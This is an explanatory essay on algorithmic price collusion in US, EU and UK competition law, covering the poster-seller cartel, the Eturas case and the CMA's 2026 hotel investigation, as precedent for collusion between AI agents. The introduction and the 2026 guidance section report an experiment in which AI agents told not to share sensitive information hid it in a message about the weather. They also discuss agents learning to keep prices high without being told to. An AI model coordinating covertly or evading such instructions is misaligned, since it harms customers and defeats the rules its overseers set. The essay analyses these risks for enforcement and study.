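# Algorithmic pricing collusion in competition enforcement as a precedent for collusion between AI agents

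## What collusion means in economics and in law

Collusion is coordination between rival firms that keeps their prices supra-competitive, meaning above the level that would result if each firm did its best against its rivals' current prices. In explicit collusion, the rivals agree, in words or through an intermediary, to limit the competition between them. In tacit collusion, the firms neither agree nor communicate, but each keeps its price high because it anticipates how the others would respond to a price cut. Customers pay a supra-competitive price either way. Competition law punishes explicit collusion with fines and, in some countries, prison, but mostly leaves tacit collusion alone.

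Pricing algorithms, software that recommends or sets prices from data, complicate this division. Since about 2015, competition authorities and private plaintiffs have brought cases alleging that such software helped rivals keep prices up. The defendants include sellers of posters on Amazon and American landlords who took rent recommendations from one company, RealPage. Nearly all the authorities' cases rested on an agreement or an exchange of confidential data.

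People concerned with advanced AI look to this field because competition authorities already act on harm that arises when several pieces of software interact, even though each may be working as its owner intended. They worry about AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has begun to share this concern. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) raises the possibility that agents with full control over prices could learn to coordinate without being told to. It also cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Agents that coordinate through prices alone would need neither an agreement nor confidential data, so the enforcement record may offer the least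 guidance on this form of coordination, which is also the most worrying.

### The temptation to undercut

Two shops that sell the same product would both earn more if both charged more, but each would earn even more by slightly undercutting the other and taking its customers. The public should want them to undercut each other, because that lowers prices. In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*, an appeals court opinion in a dispute over pipe couplings, Breyer (1988) described every firm's fear that the others will "chisel" through secret or selective price cuts.

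A small example with invented numbers shows when firms can sustain high prices. Two firms set their prices once per period. Each earns 10 per period if they compete and 15 if both charge a high price. If one undercuts while the other still charges the high price, the undercutter earns 22 in that period. A firm facing a high-priced rival would take the 22 if there were only one period, but with many periods it also has to consider its later profits. Suppose both firms follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, in which each charges the high price until one undercuts, and then both compete forever.

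How much the future counts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. A firm has a low δ if interest rates are high, or if it doubts that the market will last. Holding to the high price is worth 15 + 15δ + 15δ² and so on, which sums to 15/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 22 now and 10 in every later period, or 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds when

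15/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, and so

δ ≥ (22 − 15)/(22 − 10) = 7/12 ≈ 0.58.

The undercutter gains 7 once and loses 5 in every later period. A firm with a δ of 0.5 values all those later losses at 5, so it undercuts, while a firm with a δ of 0.7 values them at about 11.7 and keeps its price unchanged.

The threshold is the same whether or not the firms have agreed to collude, which is why economists tend to see explicit and tacit collusion as one phenomenon. Talking helps firms start colluding. Competing in every period is also stable, at any discount factor, so the firms have to settle on the high price and move to it together. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, lists this coordination problem as the first of three obstacles to collusion, followed by deterring cheating and keeping out new entrants.

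Firms can sometimes clear the first obstacle without communicating. Sethi gives the example of a lawsuit over petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, where prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. Every station displayed its price on a large sign. A station that raised its price first risked little, because it could see within hours whether the others had followed and lower its price again if they had not. Having few sellers also helps. If one of a hundred equal sellers doubles its output by cutting its price, each rival loses about 1% of its sales and may not bother to respond. With only three sellers, each rival would lose half its sales and would certainly respond.

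### What faster reactions change

In the example, the cheated firm notices and reacts after exactly one period. If a period is a year, profits flow in evenly and the reaction takes k years, the undercutter earns at the rate of 22 until the reaction and 10 afterwards, and the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 7/12. δ must then be at least 0.76 if the rival takes two years to react, 0.58 if it takes one year, as before, and 0.34 if it takes six months. If the rival reacts within a month, the minimum is about 0.002, so collusion could hold even between firms that gave next year's profits almost no weight.

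Speed can also reduce the profit from undercutting. Customers take time to notice a lower price, and if the rival matches it before many of them have switched, the undercut earns less than 22. If it earned only 16, the one-period threshold would be (16 − 15)/(16 − 10), or 1/6. If it earned 15, the firm would gain nothing by cheating. In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, the article that set the terms for most later discussion, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) argue that with pricing software, a firm whose discounts last only moments wins few sales and never gains a reputation for low prices, so it has less reason to discount. They add that software can test a price increase in seconds, whereas firms once announced increases a month ahead and waited to see who would follow.

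The example assumes that firms observe each other perfectly, but real cartels have collapsed because a member mistook an ordinary dip in demand for cheating and retaliated. Sethi argues that software with enough data can tell the two apart more reliably than a sales manager.

This analysis concerns whether collusion can last once it exists, not whether pricing software will start colluding. The example also makes collusion easier by assuming two identical firms in a market that never changes. The OECD's survey *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists reasons to doubt that software will learn to collude: it may need a long and costly period of experimentation, market conditions change in the meantime, and firms with different costs and different software have different interests. The evidence that software does learn to collude comes mainly from German petrol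 stations and from simulations of self-learning pricing algorithms, which find their own strategy by trial and error.

### Why the law prohibits the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade, but does not mention high prices. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1* lists the maximum penalties as a fine of $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, a fine of $1 million, ten years in prison, or both.

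Read literally, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would ban many ordinary business agreements. Even two people who form a partnership restrain trade between themselves, as *FactSheet AntiTrust*, an archived leaflet of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out. The Supreme Court therefore reads the statute as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, and courts apply one of two rules to decide what is unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors, chiefly those to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, are illegal per se. Once the plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the defendant may not argue that it was harmless or that the prices were fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, the defendant may then offer a justification, and the plaintiff may answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.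 The choice of rule can decide a case. Sethi cites a 2009 survey by the legal scholar Michael Carrier in which 97 per cent of full rule-of-reason cases failed because the plaintiff did not show harm to competition.

Both routes require an agreement. Firms that reach the same high price by watching each other break no rule, and American judges have openly said that the reason is practical. Breyer wrote that such pricing is undesirable, but that courts leave it alone because they can hardly devise a remedy. He asked how a judge could tell a company to ignore "the likely reactions of its competitors" when it sets its prices.

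Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, further argued that if tacit collusion were illegal, a seller in a market with few firms would not know what price it could lawfully charge. It might have to prove that its price only covered its costs, and courts would end up regulating prices as governments once did for utilities. A newcomer that charged the going rate would immediately be breaking the law, which would discourage entry that might lower prices.

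The facts of that case show how much the concession covers. Four mobile carriers sold 90 per cent of text messaging services in the United States, and they raised the price of single messages while their costs were falling. They belonged to a trade association, and the plaintiffs alleged that they exchanged price information through it. The plaintiffs' best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his own company's latest increase "colusive". Posner read the email as a complaint about tacit collusion, because the executive had written earlier that the others were doing it but "that doesn't mean we have to follow". The plaintiffs lost without a trial after three years of gathering evidence.

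Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School has argued that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion in general, a view that Posner mentions and rejects in his opinion. Sethi makes a narrower argument about software. Sethi argues that courts tolerate tacit collusion because they lack a remedy and proof, since parallel prices may simply reflect a shared rise in costs. Software makes both problems easier to solve. An expert can read the code for a rule that ties one firm's price to another's, or can run a learning system in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts. A court can then forbid that feature and leave the firm free to choose its prices. This argument conflicts with how most courts now read Section 1. It is also more persuasive for a written rule than for a learning system, because the learning system's test results depend on the simulated rivals and customers, and each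 side's expert will probably choose different ones.

There is an older precedent for banning a pricing practice that makes collusion easier. Under "basing point" pricing, all the firms in an industry calculated freight charges as if every delivery came from the same city, wherever their plants were. Each firm then knew exactly what its rivals' delivered prices should be and could spot a secret discount. Breyer recounts that the Federal Trade Commission banned the practice even where firms had drifted into it without any traditional agreement, because it could see a workable remedy. Although the Commission could not order firms to stop noticing each other, it could order them to stop using a fictitious freight charge.

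### European and British law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements between firms and concerted practices. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. According to the OECD's summary of the case law, the EU courts require some communication and a "concurrence of wills" for an agreement, and a firm may adapt to what its competitors do, or to what it expects them to do, if it decides its own policy independently. EU law also treats price-fixing as a restriction of competition "by object", a rough counterpart to the per se rule, so the authority does not have to prove its effects.

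The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 follows the same model, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination it finds there without having to prove a breach of Chapter I. It does not have to establish whether the firms had an understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

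### Proving an agreement without a confession

Cartel members seldom leave a signed document, so courts often have to infer the agreement. Parallel prices are not enough to prove one. According to the law-firm primer *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals*, the plaintiff's evidence must tend "to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently. Additional circumstances that can support an inference of agreement are called plus factors. There is no closed list, but Sethi mentions conduct against a firm's own interest, invitations to collude, contacts between competitors and exchanges of information.

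The requirement excludes parallel conduct that each firm would have chosen independently, as in the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Theatre Enterprises*. Several film distributors had refused to give a suburban cinema their new releases, but each had its own reason to prefer the downtown cinemas, which drew larger crowds, and would have refused whatever the others did. Courts have been less consistent than this case suggests. In 1946 the same court had inferred a conspiracy among the three big cigarette makers from little more than identical price rises, high concentration and falling costs, evidence that critics have called barely sufficient. Two recent appeals over hotel pricing raised the question of how plus factors apply when the parallel conduct consists of using the same software.

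Rivals can also agree without speaking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, they collude through a common intermediary, the hub, and an understanding among the rivals forms the rim that joins the spokes. In the leading American case, *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator told each of eight film distributors about its plan, said that it had invited the others, and said that the plan needed all eight. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court held that this could amount to a conspiracy without simultaneous agreement among them.

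A British tribunal applied a comparable test in *Tesco v Office of Fair Trading* (2012), which Ezrachi and Stucke summarise. The test is met when one retailer tells a supplier its future prices, intending the supplier to pass them on, and a second retailer receives them, knows how the supplier got them, and uses them to set its own prices. Under both tests, the outcome depends on what the spokes know. If each firm only has its own contract with the same supplier, there is no rim, and an American court will judge those contracts under the rule of reason.

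This is why competitively sensitive information matters so much when the hub is a software company. The term means non-public data, such as current prices or occupancy, that reduces a rival's uncertainty about what a firm will do. If a client gives the hub such data and knows that its competitors do the same, a competition authority has evidence beyond parallel prices.

### Four scenarios for software

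Ezrachi and Stucke grouped the ways software can lead to high prices into four scenarios. Authorities still use this classification, as the CMA did in its 2026 article. The table gives Ezrachi and Stucke's assessment of each scenario.

| Scenario | What the software does | Evidence of agreement | Evidence of intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Carries out a cartel that people have agreed on | Strong | Plays a limited role | Illegal per se |
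| Hub and Spoke | Sets or recommends prices for many rivals at once | Mixed | Helps to show purpose and likely effect | Per se or rule of reason |
| Predictable Agent | Reacts to rivals in a foreseeable way that each firm has programmed for itself | None | Can show motive and awareness | Possible under laws that need no agreement |
| Digital Eye | Learns its own strategy for reaching a goal such as maximum profit | None | None | Unclear |

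Existing law covers the Messenger scenario, which predates the current concern with algorithms. In the early 1990s the US government alleged that airlines were negotiating fares through the computer system in which they published them. An airline would attach a first or last ticket date to a fare, a detail of little use to passengers, and change the date over several weeks until its competitors had filed matching increases. The airlines settled under decrees that left them free to publish fares but barred most uses of these dates. An airline that wanted to propose an increase then had to charge it and risk losing customers.

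Hub and Spoke covers situations that the law may treat very differently. One vendor may pool its clients' confidential data and steer them all toward higher prices. Another may sell the same program to many firms but use public information to calculate each firm's price separately. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that authorities should examine the algorithm's design, and they treat software built to help its users collude as a classic conspiracy.

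In the Predictable Agent scenario, the firms make no agreement. Each firm writes or buys its own program, knowing that its rivals probably have something similar, and the programs match price increases and punish cuts. Simple pricing rules can also raise prices very high without anyone intending it. According to Sethi, one bookseller on Amazon priced a biology textbook at 1.27059 times another seller's price of the day before, while the other charged 0.99830 times the first seller's price. Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent, and the book reached more than $23 million.

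That was an accident and nobody profited from it, but a firm could choose its rules more carefully. Ezrachi and Stucke point to Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition without requiring an agreement, and to Article 102 of the EU treaty, on abuse of a dominant position. Under Section 5, the Commission would probably need evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the lack of any legitimate business reason, and it had lost earlier cases of this type. They also note that authorities already block mergers because they would make tacit collusion easier. The law therefore tolerates tacit collusion itself but sometimes restricts creating the conditions for it.

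The Digital Eye scenario also removes intent. A firm tells a self-learning system to maximize profit, and the system learns that the best way to do so is to keep prices high and quickly punish rivals' discounts. The developers may have foreseen this as one possibility among many without wanting it or being able to say when it would happen. Even if they built in a prohibition on price-fixing and market-sharing, the system could still arrive at tacit collusion, which is lawful.

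Ezrachi and Stucke describe the categories as nonexclusive, and a product that serves many rivals and also learns from their results could belong to two of them. The categories still work well enough as a scale. The poster sellers belong under Messenger and RealPage under Hub and Spoke. Amazon's Project Nessie comes closest to the Predictable Agent. According to the Federal Trade Commission, that program predicted whether competitors would follow a price increase. There are experiments and market studies on the Digital Eye, but hardly any cases.

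## The United Kingdom: from poster sellers on Amazon to hotel chains

The poster sellers are the simplest case in this field because people made the agreement and software only carried it out. The first charge came in April 2015, when the US Department of Justice accused David Topkins, an executive at a Californian seller of posters and framed art, of fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace, where outside firms sell through Amazon's website. In the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the head of its antitrust division called this the division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed at online commerce.

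According to the US Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), the formal charge, Topkins and people at other poster sellers discussed prices between September 2013 and January 2014 and agreed to fix those of certain posters. The sellers used commercial software that collected competitors' prices for each product and applied rules set by its user. They therefore agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms so that their prices would change together. Topkins wrote the code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The sellers then exchanged price and sales figures to check that the algorithms were working and that everyone was complying.

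In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the two sides put the affected sales at only $575,000. The Department agreed to recommend a $20,000 fine, the lowest in the guideline range, and Topkins promised to help with the rest of the investigation.

In August 2015 a grand jury indicted a British company, Trod, and its director Daniel Aston over the same price-fixing on Amazon's American site. Trod, which traded as Buy 4 Less, pleaded guilty a year later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters* (2016), the shared algorithms were meant to offer shoppers the same price for the same product. Aston was not arrested until 2018, in Spain. The department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* records that he pleaded guilty in January 2019 and that the court counted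 his five months in Spanish custody towards his six-month sentence.

### What Trod agreed with GB eye

Trod had a similar arrangement in the UK, and it lasted much longer. The CMA's published decision, *Case 50223* (2016), reproduces many of the emails. GB eye, a Sheffield company, produced posters and sold them wholesale. From about March 2010 it also sold them directly on Amazon, in competition with its own customers. Trod, its largest independent online customer, complained the loudest about being undercut.

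In March 2011 a GB eye employee tried to calm Trod by easing off price cuts. Orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. He then looked for a less costly arrangement, and on 25 March he told his colleagues that the two companies had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. They would aim for the same price, "put prices up and share the sales".

Neither side trusted the other at first. Trod complained that GB eye had not raised its prices. GB eye replied that it had done so the night before, but that Trod's software was still undercutting it. To find out whether Trod had switched that software off, GB eye lowered about five prices to Trod's level, which its employee called "the only way to check". Trod then discovered that its software had failed to save the setting meant to stop it from undercutting GB eye. Two weeks later Trod's manager angrily accused the GB eye employee of lying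 and threatened by email to go back to selling all of GB eye's posters at a loss. This threat served the same purpose as the punishment in the grim trigger strategy.

GB eye had thousands of listings and could not follow Trod's prices by hand, so in April 2011 it bought repricing software, an idea it got from Trod. The two companies used different products with different settings.

GB eye's program normally priced each product 25p below the cheapest competitor, but never below a minimum that GB eye chose for itself. GB eye made an exception for Trod by entering Trod's Amazon seller number into a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest seller. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody was cheaper, GB eye would also charge £3.99. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye would go down to £3.50, which did not break the agreement because it applied only when no outsider was cheaper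 than both companies. Trod's program also undercut competitors automatically, adjusting prices every 15 minutes, but Trod put GB eye on an "ignore list" of sellers that the program left out of its comparisons. On the day GB eye's software went live, a GB eye employee reported that the two companies had the same price on 99 per cent of listings.

Even with these settings, Trod's and GB eye's prices could differ when they were the only sellers of a product. Trod's program detected no competitor and could raise the price to Trod's maximum, while GB eye's program stopped at GB eye's maximum, which was sometimes lower. In June 2011 Trod complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap. The GB eye employee pointed out that the posters' recommended price was only £1.99, but said he was happy to raise the maximum anyway.

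Software faults also looked like cheating. In August 2012 Amazon changed its systems, and GB eye's program could no longer identify individual sellers, so its matching rule stopped working and it began to undercut Trod. A month later, with the fault still unfixed, Trod took GB eye off its ignore list and reported that prices were collapsing. The GB eye employee asked for screenshots and protested that he had no reason to provoke a price war. As a stopgap, he set his program to match the lowest price from any seller, although this would lose sales to other sellers.

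When the CMA set the fine, it counted the use of software against Trod because automation had made cheating on the cartel harder. This is probably true of deliberate cheating, since a manager who wanted to undercut the other seller would have had to change a setting and risk discovery within minutes. But the 2012 emails show that automation also caused accidental price cuts, and that two people had to explain these to each other to keep the cartel going.

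### The evidence and the penalties

GB eye reported the cartel and applied for leniency in July 2015, three months after the Topkins charge became public. It received full immunity from fines in return for its cooperation, which included staff interviews and emails. In December 2015 the CMA searched Trod's offices and an officer's home, while British police carried out searches on behalf of the US Department of Justice. The CMA also obtained records from Trod's software suppliers. Together, this evidence allowed it to trace the companies' coordination closely. One afternoon in April 2015, for example, the two companies arranged a telephone call for 16:00. At 16:46 Trod emailed its supplier asking it to put GB eye on the ignore list, and by 16:59 GB eye had thanked Trod for resetting its end. The CMA never learned what anyone said on the call, but the surrounding evidence was enough to show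 the coordination.

Without the emails, the case would have been much weaker. Many sellers match their competitors' prices, and Amazon offers them a tool for doing so. GB eye also had its own reason not to compete hard with Trod, which was a valuable customer. If each company had chosen its settings alone, the prices on Amazon might have looked the same, and the CMA would have found parallel pricing but no agreement. As it was, the CMA concluded that the companies had made an agreement, a concerted practice or both, whose object was to restrict competition.

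The CMA calculated Trod's fine from the company's yearly sales of posters and frames on Amazon UK, which it estimated at between £200,000 and £400,000. It took 26 per cent of this figure, close to the maximum of 30 per cent, and multiplied the result by 4.25 for the length of the infringement, from March 2011 to July 2015. It then added 15 per cent because a senior manager had taken part and deducted 5 per cent for cooperation. Trod could not afford the resulting fine, so the CMA cut it by about half, to £204,214. A 20 per cent discount for settling reduced it to £163,371. By then Trod was in administration, a British insolvency procedure, and had stopped trading.

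Aston, Trod's managing director, also gave a binding undertaking not to act as a director of any UK company for five years. The CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* explains that he had personally contributed to the breach. This was the first time the CMA had used its power to disqualify a director for breaking competition law, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *What are the risks for directors of being disqualified*.

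GB eye's software supplier had helped to configure the program. The CMA considered investigating whether the supplier had facilitated the agreement, but decided that this was not a priority. Ten years later, the CMA's advice to software suppliers was much sterner.

### The CMA's research, 2017 to 2021

The United Kingdom's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a submission to the OECD, describes the poster case as a "real world" agreement that software helped to carry out. It treats self-learning software that might cause harm without any such agreement as a further challenge, for which authorities would have to adapt their methods.

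The CMA's *Pricing algorithms* (2018) took up that challenge through economics rather than law. The CMA reviewed the research, spoke to other authorities and contacted a few software suppliers. It found many sellers using pricing algorithms, particularly on platforms such as Amazon. It thought that Hub and Spoke posed the most immediate risk because rivals only had to adopt the same pricing model, while the Predictable Agent and self-learning scenarios would require more advanced and more widespread algorithms.

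The CMA also pointed to a gap in the simulations that had produced collusive prices. Most of them fixed in advance which algorithm each firm used. A real firm can replace its algorithm, and the simulations did not show why it would keep one that held prices high if another could undercut its rivals and take their customers. Trod could switch to undercutting GB eye at any time, and did so whenever it took GB eye off the ignore list.

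The CMA thought algorithms were most likely to matter in markets already prone to coordination, where firms sell the same product and can see each other's prices. In such markets, algorithms might be "the last piece of the puzzle". Personalised prices would work against collusion, because a firm cannot easily detect a discount that its rival shows to only one customer. The poster cartel fits this reasoning. It covered only Amazon UK. GB eye used the same software on another site, but its employee explained that the program could not match Trod there because the site did not supply enough information about sellers.

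The paper's most practical idea was to inspect an algorithm's objective. A program that maximises the profit on each sale and gives no weight to future profits has, in effect, a discount factor δ of 0, so it should undercut whenever doing so brings an immediate gain. An authority could therefore examine a program's objective for evidence of whether it is capable of tacit collusion. This works best for self-learning pricing algorithms, whose developers write the objective as a formula. It is harder to apply to a language model given its goal in ordinary English, because an instruction such as "maximise our profits" doesn't specify a discount factor.

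The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) covered a wider range of harms, including the manipulation of consumers and the exclusion of competitors, and summarised techniques for analysing algorithmic systems. The CMA had also become somewhat more worried about collusion, which it now called "an increasingly significant risk" if firms made more use of complex pricing algorithms.

### The guidance of March 2026

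The CMA's *AI and collusion*, published on 4 March 2026, goes through Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios and is much firmer about some than others. Where rivals agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement, the CMA calls the conduct "unambiguously illegal" and gives the poster sellers as its example.

The CMA is nearly as firm about Hub and Spoke. A business may break the law if a rival's confidential information influences the price recommendations it receives, even if it never sees that information. This applies even if nobody told the business where the data came from, as long as it could reasonably have expected the recommendation to draw on a competitor's data. The CMA also warns pricing consultants that they could be liable for giving rivals recommendations based on confidential information from each of them, or for helping rivals to exchange such information. Under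 this standard, American landlords who used RealPage's recommendations could have faced investigation in Britain.

In Predictable Agent cases, the CMA can use Chapter I only if it can prove an agreement or concerted practice. Otherwise, it points to its power to investigate markets. It leaves open whether a business breaks the law if its self-learning system coordinates without anyone intending it. It describes the research as unsettled and cites one finding that the risk of coordination falls when there are more agents and they differ more from each other.

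The CMA advises businesses that use language models to set prices to consider "linguistic stress testing prompts", because an ordinary audit of the data and statistical methods may not be enough. It also suggests they consider adding explicit constraints against collusion. The CMA does not describe a procedure for the stress tests, but presumably a business would run its system in a simulated market under differently worded instructions and see whether the wording changes the prices. The wording may matter, because experiments the CMA cites found that language-model agents' pricing was sensitive to the prompt.

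The constraints are a weaker safeguard. An instruction not to share confidential data or contact rivals is clear, but the agents that had been told not to share information directly hid it in a message about the weather. An instruction not to collude tacitly is hard even to write, because it would have to tell the agent to ignore competitors' likely reactions, and Breyer doubted that a judge could order a company to do that. A business could instead forbid particular behaviour, such as matching a rival's price increase within minutes, but it would need to know which behaviour was keeping prices high.

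The CMA's leniency policy now explicitly covers exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and the agency pays rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones. These offers could work well against a hub, because a vendor's staff know what data goes into the product and some of its clients probably do too. But they depend on someone knowing about wrongdoing they can report. GB eye could report its cartel because its employee had made the deal and kept the emails. If two systems had settled on high prices by themselves, the managers of both companies might honestly believe that their software was just working well.

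The CMA says that it is actively screening markets for algorithmic collusion, which does not require an informant. It says its tools include machine learning and AI agents, and that it has built the expertise to examine pricing systems directly. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not a substitute for legal and economic analysis. The guidance mentions no algorithmic collusion case that began with a screen. A screen can find prices that look too high or too well matched, but under Chapter I the CMA would still have to show how the firms came to coordinate.

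### Remedies without proof of an understanding

The power to investigate markets avoids this problem. It comes from the Enterprise Act 2002 and is separate from the rules against cartels. An investigation usually proceeds as follows.

1. The CMA carries out a market study, a general examination of how a market is working, which it must finish within a year.
2. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market restricts competition, it can refer the market for a full investigation. The feature may be the structure of the market or the conduct of sellers or customers, so a common way of setting prices can qualify whether or not the sellers agreed on it.
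3. A group drawn from the CMA's panel of independent members then has 18 months, or up to 24 with an extension, to decide whether the feature has an adverse effect on competition.
4. If it does, the group decides on remedies. The CMA can accept binding undertakings from the firms or impose an order, which may ban a practice or even make a firm sell part of its business. The firms can challenge the decisions before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

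The Competition Commission, one of the two bodies that the CMA replaced, used the power against coordination in the cement industry. In 2014 it found that features of the British market were helping the three largest producers to coordinate. The remedies included limits on publishing recent sales data and a ban on general letters announcing price increases to all customers. Both made it harder for producers to follow what the others were doing, much as the American ban on basing-point pricing had.

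The CMA appears never to have used this power on pricing algorithms. In its 2026 guidance, it says only that it "may" be able to remedy coordination in this way, and gives no example. A similar remedy might be an order that firms stop using a rule that automatically matches competitors' price increases. The CMA does not have to measure the effects of a price-fixing agreement, but in a market investigation it has to show that competition has suffered. With software, this means separating the algorithm's effect from that of ordinary changes in costs and demand. The CMA also cannot fine anyone for what they did before the order. The power is therefore better suited to stopping unintended coordination than to deterring firms from risking it.

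### The hotel investigation

In its current case, opened on 24 February 2026, the CMA is investigating Hilton, Marriott, IHG (the owner of InterContinental) and the American property data company CoStar under Chapter I over data sharing. Zekaria (2026), in *Hilton, IHG Hotels, Marriott, CoStar probed by UK CMA over data-sharing*, reported the announcement on 2 March, two days before the guidance appeared.

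The CMA suspects that the three hotel chains shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a data service that CoStar owns. STR collects figures from hotels so that they can compare their performance with the market's. According to The Caterer's *Hilton, IHG and Marriott under CMA investigation for information sharing*, STR's data comes from 90,000 hotels with 11.8 million rooms in more than 190 countries.

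The announcement contains no allegation that the chains agreed on room rates or that STR recommended any. British law can prohibit an exchange of information even without an agreement like the one between Trod and GB eye. In its poster decision, the CMA summarised the case law: a concerted practice can arise from indirect contact between competitors if the object or effect of that contact is to influence how one of them behaves in the market. Contact through a data company can therefore qualify.

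Much will depend on how detailed and recent STR's figures are. A manager can learn little about any single competitor from an average across hundreds of hotels, but could learn a good deal from a daily average across four hotels in the same street. The CMA also acknowledges that such services can lower costs and help hotels adjust their prices to demand, and it will have to take these benefits into account.

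The case was still at an early stage in mid-2026. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) lists February to August 2026 as the period for gathering information. The CMA had not decided whether it had enough evidence for a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case and which the companies can answer before any final decision. It stressed that nobody should assume the companies had broken the law.

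In Bisnow's *UK Watchdog Investigating Hoteliers, CoStar Over Data Sharing*, CoStar said it expected the investigation to last six months and was happy to assist. HOTELS's *UK watchdog opens probe into three hotel chains and CoStar* reported that Hilton and IHG also promised to cooperate, while Marriott did not immediately respond. CoStar also said it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a long-standing service that companies and governments had used for decades. That history may help CoStar show that hotels have legitimate uses for the data, but it does not settle whether competing chains also learned too much about each other from it.

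## The European Union: the Eturas judgment and the rules built on it

The CMA's hotel case depends on whether competitors can coordinate through a service they all use, without contacting each other. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2016, in a case about a Lithuanian booking system for package holidays. The system limited the discounts that travel agencies could easily give, but did not calculate prices. The Court had to decide when a firm that uses a common system becomes a party to collusion. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities, has since relied on the Court's answer in its guidance on pricing software.

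### A cap on discounts

The company Eturas licensed its booking system, E-TURAS, to travel agencies that sold holidays on their own websites. The agencies set their own prices, and nothing in the licence allowed Eturas to change them. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the Court's account of the events. On 25 August 2009, the director of Eturas sent an email headed "Vote" to several agencies, or at least to one, asking whether to cut the online discount from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator announced through its internal mailbox that, from 14:00 that day, the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3 per cent to 3 per cent. The administrator wrote that this would protect the agencies' commission and "normalise the conditions of competition".

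An agency could still give a customer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight agencies' websites then advertised 3 per cent discounts.

After one of the agencies reported the arrangement, Lithuania's Competition Council found in June 2012 that Eturas and 30 agencies had colluded from August 2009 until the end of March 2010. The fines came to about €1.5 million, according to the Council, and the agency that reported the arrangement paid nothing. The Council reasoned that every agency that stayed in the system without objecting could expect the others to apply the same cap, so the agencies had indirectly told each other what discounts they would give without needing to meet.

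The agencies replied that Eturas had acted alone. Some said they had never received or read the message, because E-TURAS brought in a tiny part of their turnover. They had kept using it because they had no alternative and could not afford to build their own system. Several had not sold any holidays through it while the cap was in force.

This was a serious defence, because the investigators had established only that the message went to at least two of the agencies, and users had to open a message to read it. The case against many of the agencies assumed that they had read it or should have. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court doubted whether it could punish anyone on that basis and referred the question to the Court of Justice.

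### What an agency had to know

The Court of Justice started from the settled rule that even indirect contact between competitors can amount to a concerted practice. It had also long treated silent attendance at a cartel meeting as a sign of participation, because a firm that hears the plan and neither objects nor reports it encourages the others and makes the cartel harder to detect. A travel agency that read the message and did nothing was in much the same position.

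A concerted practice requires that firms coordinate with each other, that they then act on the market, and that the coordination causes their conduct. But the Court presumes the causal link when a firm remains active on the market, since the firm will normally take account of what it has learned. If the Competition Council could prove that an agency knew about the message, the Lithuanian court could therefore presume that the agency had taken part unless the agency showed otherwise.

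The Court was stricter about proving that knowledge. It held that the presumption of innocence prevents a judge from concluding, merely because Eturas sent the message, that an agency ought to have known its contents. The judge may presume that the agency had read the message if other "objective and consistent" evidence supports this. The agency must have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it had not looked at the relevant part of the system or had looked only later. National law determines how much evidence is enough.

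If an authority cannot show that an agency knew about the message, it cannot treat the agency as a participant just because the software capped its discounts. The authority would need other evidence that the agency had tacitly consented.

An agency that did know could escape liability by distancing itself from the plan. A firm at a cartel meeting has to make its opposition clear to the others there, but the users of E-TURAS could not tell who else had received the message. The Court therefore accepted a clear objection to the administrator. It would also accept a report of the cap to the authorities, or evidence that the agency had systematically given discounts above 3 per cent.

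The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania applied these answers in May 2016. According to its *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case* (2016), the court examined the evidence against each agency separately, looking for admissions or for signs such as a discount that fell after the agency learned of the cap. It cancelled the fines of agencies that had opposed the restriction or whose knowledge of it the Council had failed to prove. Eturas remained liable, as did the agencies that knew and did not object.

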